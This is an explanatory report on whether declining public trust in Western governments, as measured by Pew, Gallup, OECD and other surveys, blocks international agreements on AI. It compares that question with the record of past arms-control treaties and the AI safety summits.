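# Public trust in Western institutions and the prospects for international agreements on AI

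## The kinds of trust and agreement in question

Political trust is people's confidence that their government and political institutions will do what is right or perform as they should. It has long been falling in several large Western democracies, and many people conclude that governments with so little trust at home cannot make or keep a global agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to back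 an international slowdown. Yet by the end of the month neither the US nor the Chinese government was willing to slow down, according to *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, by the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2026).

In its strongest form, the argument from distrust is that people who distrust their government would refuse the sacrifice a slowdown requires, which means giving up money and perhaps a lead over rivals. A treaty needs approval at home, and legislators who answer to distrustful voters would withhold it. If the treaty passed anyway, the next election would bring in someone who campaigned against it. Voters who doubt their own parliament would also not hand power to inspectors from an international agency. Foreign governments can see all this, so they would never take the government's promise seriously.

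*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, makes a version of the argument. It lists four barriers that together make cooperation on AI "near impossible", including a sharp fall in trust in media, government and science across democracies over two decades. According to the paper, this fall hinders cooperation because people lose a shared set of facts. If they cannot agree on what counts as evidence, they cannot agree on how dangerous AI is or whether someone has broken the rules, and support for intervention falls.

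Saunders, in *The United States Has Become a Low-Trust Society*, argues that where institutions within a country lack legitimacy, people see compromise as naive, restraint as suspicious and enforcement as tyrannical. People also cooperate less voluntarily, so governments spend more on monitoring them. Rudnev (2025), a Ukrainian civil engineer writing under a pseudonym, argues that every plan for surviving advanced AI assumes humanity can still coordinate when it matters, and that this ability is failing in the West too. Rudnev asks readers whether this overgeneralises from one case, the collapse of ties between Ukraine and Russia.

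None of the three argues every step from voters' distrust to a failed treaty, so the steps in between need separate evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues write mostly about facts, Saunders about domestic government, and Rudnev about a personal experience of war and propaganda.

### Four kinds of trust

The argument is appealing partly because it uses one word, "trust", for four different relationships. Political trust is people's trust in the institutions that govern them. These include representative institutions (parliaments, elected governments and parties) and implementing institutions (the civil service, courts and police), which carry out decisions and in most countries are not elected. Social trust is trust between people. *Three forms of trust and their association* (Newton and Zmerli, 2011) divides it into particular trust, which covers people one knows, and general trust, which extends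 to strangers. General trust is the kind that matters for large-scale cooperation. People can also trust or distrust international organisations such as the United Nations (UN). The fourth kind, trust between states, is one government's judgement of whether another will keep its word.

Different kinds of trust can change in different directions. In *Trust in a Changing World*, Justino and Samarin (2024) used the World Values Survey, which has used similar questions around the world since 1981. They found that trust in governments and parliaments had declined on average since 1999, while trust between people had risen in some places and fallen in others. Trust in the UN also weakened over that period, but worldwide it remained higher than trust in national political institutions, so people who have lost trust in their own government have not necessarily lost trust in international institutions.

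A survey experiment on AI provides similar evidence. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between regulatory schemes whose features varied. Those with more confidence in their national government leaned more towards government rather than private authority. Those with more confidence in the UN leaned only slightly more towards international rather than national rules. The researchers made no predictions about these comparisons in advance, so the findings are exploratory, but they suggest that the two kinds of confidence are related to different choices.

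China is the clearest example of how very high trust in a government at home earns it little trust from other states. Fewer than 3 percent of Chinese respondents in the latest wave of the World Values Survey reported having no trust at all in their government. Justino and Samarin warn that people in non-democratic countries tend to overstate their support, so the true share is probably higher. In CBS News's *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts said that suspicion between Washington and Beijing could prove as dangerous as the technology itself.

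Surveys can measure public trust. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, uses one set of questions to measure confidence in the international order and another to measure trust in the United States, China and Russia. In negotiations, though, officials' opinions are the ones that count. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat trust between officials as the central issue because they think both sides would do better to avoid a race to build superintelligence if each could count on the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies in effect that a pact can work without such trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Neither position depends on what voters think of their own government.

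### What states could agree to

Like "trust", "a global agreement" is a loose phrase. International AI coordination covers any arrangement in which states adjust what they do about AI in response to what other states do, and these arrangements differ greatly in what they require of states.

Of the kinds of agreement, shared scientific assessment requires the least of governments, which nominate experts, pay for their work and let them publish. The United Kingdom convened the panel that produced the International AI Safety Report. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* quotes the report's finding that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate". The UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

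A government that signs a joint statement risks some embarrassment later. There are many such statements. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* lists the Bletchley Declaration, the Hiroshima AI Process and the Group of Seven's code of conduct, and says that AI governance has become remarkably good at producing principles.

Technical standards cost more because they change how companies build and test products. Companies bear most of that cost, often gladly, since a common standard opens foreign markets. Tech Policy Press' *A proposed scheme for international diplomacy on AI governance* cites the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets standards, as evidence that companies can agree even when talks between hostile states stall. The drawback is that corporate interests gain a say in what is agreed.

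A crisis channel commits each side to answer when the other calls, and perhaps to admit that something has gone wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues want such channels modelled on the Cold War's "red phones". The United States and China discussed one for AI at their September 2026 summit.

States that agree to limits give something up. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. The two governments remained rivals and set up no inspections to check compliance. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) favors extending this precedent.

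The most demanding form of agreement is a binding treaty with verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to propose an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Scher concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous work from benign. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* calls a "trust but verify" agreement difficult but well within the reach of existing statecraft. Chatham House is far less hopeful, arguing that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty.

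Wilkinson and colleagues find that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Governments with little public trust therefore already coordinate on AI in less demanding ways. The remaining dispute is over whether they can agree on real limits, especially a treaty with inspectors.

### From distrust to a failed agreement

The argument has five links, and each rests on assumptions of its own.

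1. Public support. People who distrust their government must be less willing than others to accept rules on AI and the costs that come with them. The reverse is possible. High distrust tends to raise demand for strict regulation, according to IPS Journal's *Tech’s own goal*, which cites the treatment of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. That was distrust of an industry, however, and many people distrust both industry and government.

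2. Ratification, the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding on a state. Distrust can block it only if the agreement needs a vote at all, and if the legislators fear distrustful voters more than they value the deal. Political scientists use the term win-set for all the international deals that would gain the approval they need at home. On this argument, distrust shrinks the win-set until nothing worthwhile is left in it.

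3. Durability. Distrust must bring to power governments that abandon their predecessors' agreements, and leaving must be easy. The United States has withdrawn from climate accords and the World Health Organization, so departures certainly happen. Whether public distrust caused them is a separate question.

4. Delegation, which means giving an international body authority to set rules, inspect or decide disputes. People who distrust national institutions must distrust international ones as well, and governments must heed them. A citizen with a low opinion of politicians at home might just as well welcome an outside inspector.

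5. Belief abroad. Foreign governments must read low trust at home as a sign that a country's promises will not last, and must have no other way to protect themselves. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular among people who work on AI risk, asks whether any American administration would keep its word on a pause, even one made by treaty. But the breach the commenter fears most is a secret one by an intelligence or military agency, which has little to do with voters.

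The argument holds if any one of these five effects is strong enough to stop a treaty. Rebutting it is much harder than defending it, because a critic has to show that every effect is weak or that governments can get around it. The argument applies less well to less demanding forms of coordination, since only a treaty faces all five effects. A scientific panel needs no ratification and takes no authority away from anyone. A crisis channel needs two governments and some belief that the other side will answer. Two presidents can agree on a limit without asking their legislatures, although it may not last once either leaves office.

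### Other explanations for weak coordination

Even if public trust is low and coordination on AI is weak, low trust need not be the cause, because great-power rivalry would be enough to explain weak coordination. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* explains the failure of preventive agreements almost entirely through national interests and timing. Leicht argues that the United States has little to gain from bargaining with others because it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes. Verification would expose secrets that the United States and China both guard, and smaller countries have no leverage. AI also moves so fast that governments' priorities will have changed before a treaty is ready to sign. Public distrust plays no part in this account. It also cannot easily explain why China's government rejects calls to slow down, since that government faces no distrustful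 electorate.

Commercial interest is another candidate. Companies have reason to resist disclosure and limits on what their models can do, and they have far more money than their regulators. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026, compared with the €1 billion that the European Union set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act. Amodei, in an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Rivalry and profit also reinforce each other. Landemore and Tang point out that the main argument American companies and officials make against binding rules is that China would win.

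Some leaders do not believe AI is dangerous, or consider the danger less important than the race to develop it. In September 2026 President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hurried regulation would lose the race to China, CBS News reported. President Xi Jinping had spoken in June of a possible "loss of control" of the technology, but Beijing did not slow down. Because a leader can change course in a week, while public trust usually shifts over years, a sudden breakthrough or collapse in talks is more likely to come from leaders than from the public.

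The explanations overlap. Distrust may help elect leaders who dislike treaties, and the leaders' views would then be one way that distrust makes agreements less likely. But showing this requires more evidence than the fact that trust is low and agreements are few.

### The West and the safety community

In this report, the West means the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the member states of the European Union, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. Trust varies a good deal among them. The Loop's *Can political trust be rebuilt?* describes a long erosion of trust in the United States and high trust in Denmark that does not appear to be declining, with the United Kingdom in between. The countries also differ in how much they matter to an agreement. According to The Korea Times, the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the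 European Union about 5 percent, so distrust in the United States could hurt a treaty far more than trust in Denmark could help it.

The safety community consists of the researchers, institutes, campaigners and company safety staff who work to reduce severe risks from AI. It includes treaty designers such as Scher and protest groups such as PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, spoke at a recent Stop the AI Race protest, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Members inside the companies include Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The community also has members outside the West, such as Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who has written that the danger of human extinction is growing by the day. Chief executives such as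 Amodei and Altman fall outside the community, even when they share its fears, because they also decide how fast their companies develop AI.

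## How far public trust in Western institutions has fallen

The argument from distrust starts from the claim that opinion polls show Western publics trusting their governments much less than they used to. Political scientists disagreed for years about whether this was true. Some saw a decline across almost all rich democracies since the 1960s or 1970s. Others, looking mostly at western Europe from the 1980s onwards, saw "trendless fluctuations", meaning that trust rose and fell without a lasting trend.

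Both camps had data, but often on different countries, periods and institutions. One researcher could find stable trust in the police while another found declining trust in parliament in the same country.

### Combining the surveys

In 2025 a team led by the political scientist Viktor Valgarðsson published the largest attempt to settle the dispute. It combined 3,377 surveys carried out in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019, with more than five million respondents, according to the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025).

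The surveys came from 50 projects, which worded their questions differently and offered different numbers of answer options. The researchers reduced every answer to either trust or no trust. They then used a statistical model that treats the share of trusting answers in each survey as an imperfect measure of an underlying level of trust that changes over time. The model adjusts for the fact that some questions consistently draw more trusting answers than others, so that a difference in wording between pollsters is not mistaken for a change of opinion. For regional and worldwide trends, the researchers used only the 89 countries that had been democracies for most of the period.

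They also checked whether trust in different institutions moves together. Within a country, trust in parliament, government and political parties rose and fell almost together. Trust in the police barely followed them, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.17, where 1 means two things move exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. The civil service and the courts fell in between. These differences are the statistical reason to treat representative and implementing institutions separately, and they explain much of the earlier disagreement.

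Across democracies, trust in parliament fell by about 0.29 percentage points a year between 1990 and 2019, or eight to nine points in total. Trust in government fell by about seven points. Over the same period, trust in the police rose by roughly 13 points and trust in the civil service by about five. Trust in the legal system showed no clear trend worldwide, but it has risen in western Europe and North America since the 1990s.

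By one estimate, trust fell eight or nine points over a generation, which is less than talk of a collapse would suggest. A second method showed a much bigger fall, from 52.5 percent of people trusting parliament in 1990 to 34.5 percent in 2019. Countries with many surveys can dominate that calculation, so the smaller estimate is probably the better guide to a typical democracy. A third method also showed a fall, but the size of the fall is much less certain than its direction.

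The study only partly refutes the idea of trendless fluctuation. The University of Southampton counts 36 democracies in which trust in parliament declined and six in which it rose. In most countries, though, the researchers found no clear trend, which is roughly what the sceptics had said. For some countries the data cover too few years to tell. The margins of uncertainty at the start and end of the period also often overlap. Valgarðsson's team replies that people would consider a ten-point fall in trust within an electorate important even if most voters had not changed their minds. That is a fair answer to anyone who denies an overall decline, but it doesn't support the claim that trust has fallen in every democracy.

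Trust in parliament fell in the United States, France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Cyprus, Iceland and Australia. It also fell in many of the European Union's eastern members, including Czechia, Hungary and Romania. The decline was gradual in France, but in most of the other western European countries trust dropped sharply around the 2008 financial crisis. In Canada, trust in government has fallen more clearly than trust in parliament. In the United Kingdom, trust in both parliament and government has fallen gradually over recent decades. It recovered slightly around the Brexit referendum, but the recovery seems not to have lasted. British trust in the police and the legal system fell until 2008 and then began to rise.

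Trust in representative institutions rose in Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and New Zealand. The only other exception to the decline was Ecuador, which is outside the West. None of these countries is large. Trust fell in the United States, and a treaty on AI would achieve little without US participation.

The simplest reading is that people in many democracies have lost trust in the politicians they elect but still trust the state institutions that carry out those politicians' decisions. Valgarðsson's team finds this worrying for democracy, because a leader with authoritarian aims could take advantage of public trust in the police and distrust of parliament. The claim in the argument from distrust that "people no longer trust their institutions" is therefore too broad, because people trust some institutions more than they did in 1990.

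### The American record

That study's data end in 2019, before the pandemic. One US series goes back further and continues to the present. Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans how often they trust "the government in Washington to do what is right". The published figure is the share who answer "just about always" or "most of the time", so anyone who gives a weaker answer counts as distrustful, even if their doubts are mild.

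*Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), written for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, gives the full series. The share of Americans who gave one of the two trusting answers was 73 percent in 1958 and peaked at 77 percent in 1964. It then fell for a decade and a half. It was 62 percent in 1968, during the Vietnam War, and 53 percent in 1972. By the end of 1974, after the Watergate scandal had driven President Richard Nixon from office, it was 36 percent, and by 1980 it was only about a quarter.

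Most of the decline in Americans' trust was over by 1980. Trust recovered to the low or mid 40s for much of the 1980s, then sank to 17 percent in one poll in June 1994. It reached 60 percent in another in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Iraq War and the financial crisis followed, and the smoothed trend has stayed below 30 percent since 2007. The figure for September 2025 was 17 percent, down from 22 percent in May 2024. That is close to the bottom of the range and the same as in the June 1994 poll.

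Nor does a change of five points mean much. In October 2011 Pew found that 20 percent of Americans trusted the government, and about two weeks later CBS News and *The New York Times* found 10 percent. Two polls from October 2008 found 31 and 17 percent. The results differ because pollsters reach different people and ask different questions before the one about trust, not because trust changed that much within days.

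Pollsters who asked something similar in 2026 mostly found about a quarter of Americans trusting the government:

- A survey by Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 24 percent of registered voters in May trusted the federal government to do the right thing all or most of the time. Its monthly readings earlier in the year ran between 27 and 29 percent.
- A Fox News poll in June found 25 percent, the lowest in that network's polling, down from 32 percent a year earlier, according to The Daily Beast's *Trust in US government falls to record low, Fox News poll finds*.

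These figures are higher than Pew's 17 percent, but they do not show that trust recovered after September 2025, because the question wording differs and Napolitan's pollsters surveyed only registered voters. Trust fell within the Fox News series, where the comparison is more reliable.

The polling company Gallup asks Americans how much trust they have in each part of the government and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount". *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that all the main measures were at record lows by September 2026. Trust was 33 percent for the executive branch, 28 percent for Congress and 46 percent for the courts. The previous low for the executive branch was 40 percent, which Gallup recorded in both 1974 and 2024, according to International Business Times' *Trust In the Executive Branch Hits Lowest Level Ever* (2026).

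The Gallup measure most relevant to treaty-making is trust in the government's handling of international problems. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* put that figure at 45 percent in 2025. International Business Times reports that it then fell by 12 points in a year, more than trust in the executive branch or in the handling of domestic problems. The drop is too large to be explained by the margin of error of about four points. But it is recent and came during one presidency, so it may reflect that presidency's foreign policy more than any lasting change in how Americans see diplomacy.

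Americans have much more trust in governments closer to home. Scribner (2026), in *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters*, reports that in the same September survey, 67 percent trusted their local government and 55 percent their state government. Trust in the democratic judgement of the American people as a whole had fallen from 86 percent in 1976 to 51 percent.

### When the presidency changes hands

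When the US presidency changes party, trust in the federal government rises among supporters of the new president's party and falls among supporters of the other, and these shifts partly cancel out in the national figures. In May 2024, under Joe Biden, 35 percent of Democrats and 11 percent of Republicans trusted the government in Washington, counting independents with the party they lean towards. In September 2025, under Donald Trump, 9 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans did. After the 2020 election, the shift went the other way. Between August 2020 and April 2021, trust rose from 12 to 36 percent among Democrats and fell from 28 to 9 percent among Republicans, while the national figure rose only from 20 to 24 percent. According to Bell, supporters of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more since the 1970s, although Republicans used to react more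 strongly than Democrats to a change of president.

Trust swings far more in Gallup's surveys. Between 2024 and 2025, Republican trust in the executive branch rose by 83 points, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Public trust in government shifts depending on which party holds power*. Democratic trust in the executive and in the government's handling of domestic and international problems fell by between 56 and 78 points. Overall trust stayed about the same. No institution improves or worsens that much in a year, so people asked about "the executive branch" evidently think of the president.

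Answers to other questions about the state of the country follow the same pattern. *The American People Are in a Sour Mood* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026) reports that the share of Republicans who thought their side was winning more often than losing in politics rose from 15 percent during Biden's last year to 60 percent after the first year of Trump's second term.

The trust question measures more than party loyalty. In 1964, 73 percent of Republicans trusted the government even though a Democrat was president, but in September 2025, under a Republican president, only 26 percent did. Trust can also fall among members of the president's party while he is in office. The Fox News poll of June 2026 found that 63 percent of Republicans did not trust the government, up from 48 percent the summer before.

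So the answers reflect both people's opinion of the current president and a more lasting doubt about Washington. The lasting doubt makes it harder for any administration to negotiate an agreement. Opinions of the president switch along party lines when the other party takes office, so a single year's figure is a poor guide to how Americans would receive a treaty signed by a different president.

### Europe, Canada and Australia since the pandemic

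For most other Western countries, the best recent figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mainly rich democracies. It asked people in 33 member countries, mostly in September to November 2025, to rate their trust in each institution from 0 to 10. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) counts answers of 6 or more as high or moderately high trust, and answers of 4 or less as low or no trust. On average, 40 percent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43 percent had low or no trust.

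Average trust in national governments has been roughly stable since 2021. In the 18 countries with figures for all three rounds of the survey, it was 43.2 percent in 2021, 40.8 percent in 2023 and 42.7 percent in 2025. Trust in national parliaments is lower, at 37 percent, and has also been roughly stable since 2021, according to the OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026). Four years is a short period, and 2021 was an unusual starting point because the pandemic seems to have temporarily raised trust in many governments. The survey cannot show whether the long decline has ended, but it is evidence against the idea that trust is now collapsing across the West.

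The differences between countries are much larger than the changes in the average.

| Share with high or moderately high trust, 2025 (percent) | National government | Parliament | Civil service | Police | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 62 | 61 | 62 | 77 | 72 |
| Australia | 51 | 49 | 60 | 73 | 58 |
| Canada | 50 | 50 | 51 | 65 | 61 |
| Denmark | 44 | 45 | 43 | 73 | 77 |
| Germany | 35 | 35 | 49 | 64 | 58 |
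| United Kingdom | 33 | 30 | 39 | 52 | 55 |
| Greece | 24 | 25 | 24 | 44 | 39 |
| France | 22 | 24 | 51 | 65 | 45 |
| OECD average | 40 | 37 | 46 | 63 | 54 |

In France, more than twice as many people trust the civil service as trust the national government, and almost three times as many trust the police. Denmark, the usual example of a high-trust country, is only four points above average for trust in its government, and stands out more for trust in its police and courts.

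Trust in a national government can also change quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, it rose from 36 to 59 percent in Iceland and fell from 34 to 22 percent in France. It rose by at least eight points in both Norway and Portugal, and fell by about as much in Greece and Slovakia. These two-year changes are at least as large as the whole decline that Valgarðsson's team estimated for three decades, so one survey round is weak evidence of a country's long-term direction.

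The United Kingdom recently went against the long-run pattern. From 2023 to 2025, trust in the national government rose from 29 to 33 percent, in parliament from 24 to 30, and in political parties from 12 to 24. Trust in the police, the civil service and the courts fell over the same period. The 2024 general election may have contributed to the rises. But trust in the news media also nearly doubled, from 19 to 37 percent, and such a broad rise may mean that different sorts of people answered the two surveys. In most countries, pollsters recruited respondents online to fill quotas that match the population rather than drawing them at random.

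Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, provides a longer record of whether Europeans tend to trust their government. In Greece, more than half did in 2004. By 2012, during an economic crisis that cost the country a quarter of its output, only 7 percent did. The share recovered to no more than 37 percent at its highest points in 2015 and 2020, still below the average of 44 percent before 2008. Unemployment has since almost halved, from 16 percent in 2020 to 8.5 percent in 2025, yet Greek trust in government fell again in the OECD survey between 2023 and 2025. Greece is an extreme case, but it shows that trust can remain low long after the economy improves.

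### Comparing one country with another

The United States did not take part in the OECD survey. The Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, asked Americans an identical question in the spring of 2026 and found that 27 percent trusted the federal government. That would place the country 31st of 39, level with Latvia and above France, according to the non-profit's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*.

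Recent surveys put American trust in the national government at 17, 25, 27 or 33 percent. Part of the difference is timing, but most of it probably comes from how the questions are worded, because "most of the time" is a harder standard to meet than "a fair amount". Comparing a Pew figure for the United States with an OECD figure for Germany would make the American public look more unusual than it is.

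Some well-known measures are even less suitable because they cover more than government. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports average confidence of 27 percent across 14 institutions, some of them private. The headline index of the Trust Barometer, published each year by the public relations firm Edelman, averages trust in government, business, the media and non-governmental organisations, so it can rise while trust in government falls. Anyone using the Barometer to judge political trust needs its separate figure for government.

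International trust rankings are also hard to interpret because the countries at the top are often authoritarian. Valgarðsson notes in The Loop that China consistently comes first. In eastern Europe and central Asia, his team found rising trust in parliament only in Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and, since 2000, Russia. People in such countries may really approve of their governments or, as Justino and Samarin warned, they may overstate their support.

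Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They show one group a few harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A second group, chosen at random, gets the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "I trust the central government". Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with, but the difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 90 percent say they agree with it when asked directly, the 30-point gap is an estimate of the share hiding their views. The method needs large samples to be precise, and very cautious people may still give a safe answer.

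China tops the rankings in surveys that ask people directly whether they trust their government. Direct questions are least reliable where criticism is dangerous, so China's ranking is poor evidence that its government has the trust at home that Western governments have lost. Switzerland is a better benchmark because people there can say what they think, and most of them still trust their government.

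### Why trust fell

In the United States, most of the decline in trust coincided with Vietnam, Watergate and the economic troubles of the 1970s. In Greece and much of southern Europe, trust fell with the 2008 financial crisis. Neither explanation applies everywhere. The financial crisis cannot explain the American decline, which was mostly complete by 1980, and Denmark and Sweden went through the same crisis without a lasting loss of trust in parliament.

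Only 31 percent of people in OECD countries believe that people like them have a say in what the government does, and those who believe this are much more likely to trust it, according to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026). People who think their government bases its decisions on good evidence, or considers future generations, are also more trusting. Of those who named corruption among their country's three biggest problems, 28 percent trusted their government, compared with 54 percent of those who named an environmental problem. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that trust is also lower on average among women, younger adults and people with little formal education.

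These are correlations, and the causation could run either way. People who already distrust the government will tend to assume that it ignores evidence and takes bribes. The OECD found that where trust had changed markedly since 2023, opinions about how the government handles complex decisions had usually changed with it. This could mean that performance affects trust, or that a general change of mood affected every answer.

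Lower trust is not always a bad sign. The OECD says it is normal in a democracy for citizens to be more sceptical of politicians than of judges or the police. Valgarðsson argues in The Loop for "critical trust", in which people watch their leaders closely but still believe in the democratic process and in most politicians' good intentions. Surveys that sort people into trusting and distrusting do not separate watchful citizens from those who have given up on politics, and the two groups might react very differently to a treaty.

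Polls show a long fall in trust in elected bodies in many democracies, including the United States, France, Italy and Spain. But trust in the police and civil service has risen, and trust in parliament has grown in some countries, so the polls are not evidence of a collapse of trust in public institutions across the West. A single cause is unlikely because trust fell at different times in different countries.

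## Agreements reached when trust was high and when it was low

If public distrust stops governments from making international agreements, the United States should have made them much more easily in the early 1960s, when about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government, than in the decades since. As a rough check, the table lists ten well-known outcomes alongside the share of Americans who trusted the federal government always or most of the time in the same year. The percentages come from polls that Bell collected. For years with several polls, the table gives the lowest and highest results.

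| Agreement | What it required | US trust that year (percent) | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | No poll (73 in 1958, 77 in 1964) | Senate approved it 80–19 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No spread of nuclear weapons to more states | 62 | Senate approved it 83–15 in 1969 |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | A freeze on US and Soviet missile launchers; limits on missile defences | 53 | Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88–2; both houses of Congress approved SALT I |
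| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Cuts in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 41–47 | Senate approved it 83–0 in 1988 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destruction of US and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range | 41–47 | Senate approved it 93–5 in 1988 |
| START I, 1991 | Deep cuts in US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 35–47 | Senate approved it 93–6 in 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified 1997 | Destruction of chemical weapons; inspection of chemical plants | 22–39 | Senate approved it 74–26 |
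| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 vote | No nuclear explosions at all | 30–38 | Senate rejected it, with 48 for and 51 against |
| New START, 2010 | Caps on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 18–26 | Senate approved it 71–26; it expired in February 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | National climate pledges and regular reporting | 19 | President Barack Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote |

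The United States joined some of these agreements when most Americans trusted the government and others when only about a fifth did. In the case of START I, trust fell sharply between signature and approval. It was about 45 percent in polls from early 1991, around the time of the Gulf War, but only 22 and 29 percent in polls from October 1992, when the Senate approved the treaty with just six senators opposed.

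The one rejection did not come at a low point in trust either. In polls taken before and after the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, 23 and 32 percent of Americans said they trusted the government. In two polls taken in the weeks before it rejected the test ban in October 1999, 38 and 30 percent did. Republicans held the majority in both years, so their senators decided both votes. Among Republican voters, trust was 25 percent in June 1997 and 35 and 27 percent in the two polls of autumn 1999. Yet 29 Republican senators voted for the chemical weapons treaty and only four for the test ban. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, supported the chemical weapons treaty but opposed the test ban. Many senators also doubted that monitors could detect small underground explosions, or that American warheads would stay reliable without tests.

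The Senate approved New START in even less promising conditions. In October 2010, a CBS News and *New York Times* poll found that 7 percent of Republicans trusted the government. Two months later, 13 Republican senators voted for the nuclear treaty, which a Democratic president had negotiated with Russia.

Treaty inspections became more intrusive as American trust in government fell, even though inspection might seem to be the part of a treaty that most needs trust. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had hoped to ban all nuclear tests. The US government wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government would accept no more than three, so they settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests and required no inspections. The 1972 agreements relied on each side watching the other by satellite. The INF Treaty, signed when fewer than half of Americans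 trusted the federal government, was the first to let each superpower station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention then opened private American factories to international inspectors. Soviet secrecy had been the main obstacle in 1963, and it eased when Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy.

Senate opposition to the treaties in the table has grown, which does fit the argument from distrust. No treaty drew more than 19 votes against before 1993, and every one that has reached a vote since then has drawn at least 26. The Montreal Protocol allows a nearly like-for-like comparison. The Senate approved the original without a single vote against in March 1988, when polls that year put trust at 39 to 44 percent. In September 2022 it approved the Kigali Amendment, which extends the protocol to another group of chemicals, by 69 votes to 27. Trust that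 May was 20 percent.

### Too few cases, too many causes

Ten outcomes, only one of them a rejection, are far too few to measure the effect of trust. They are also not independent, since two date from the same year and most involve the same pair of rivals and the same kind of weapon. The trust figures are too imprecise for fine comparisons. Pollsters found that 22 percent of Americans trusted the government in August 1997 and 39 percent did in October, which is larger than the difference in trust between the year of the chemical weapons vote and the year of the test ban vote. Comparing those two years shows at most that trust was not clearly lower when the Senate rejected the test ban treaty.

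A bigger problem is that trust was high early in the period and low late in it, and other things changed over the same decades. The Cold War ended, and the two parties went from often voting together on foreign policy to seldom doing so. The growing number of votes against treaties could therefore reflect distrust, party conflict or the absence of the Soviet threat that had made arms control urgent.

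Particular circumstances also explain individual treaties better than public trust does. The Partial Test Ban followed the Cuban missile crisis by less than a year. The large American producers of the ozone-destroying chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol expected to sell the substitutes. New START expired because the United States and Russia had used its only permitted extension in 2021 and did not replace the treaty. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Trust in Washington was 17 percent in the last Pew poll before New START expired, barely lower than when the Senate approved the treaty.

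The table also leaves out agreements that nobody tried to make. A president who expects to lose a vote in the US Senate may never submit the treaty, or may never open talks. Negotiators left binding emissions targets out of the Paris Agreement partly because a treaty with them would have needed Senate approval. If distrust mainly makes governments less ambitious, it would lead to many weak treaties but few rejected ones.

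Countries have reached serious treaties when public trust was low, so distrust does not make them impossible. It may still make them rarer or less ambitious. The AI record is useful here because all of it falls within a period of very low American trust.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government invited ministers and company leaders to Bletchley Park for the first global summit on AI safety. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promises cooperation on identifying the risks. Five months earlier, Pew had found that 16 percent of Americans trusted their government, a lower share than in 2025.

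Ministers met again in Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign. That same month, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI, which produced no joint statement.

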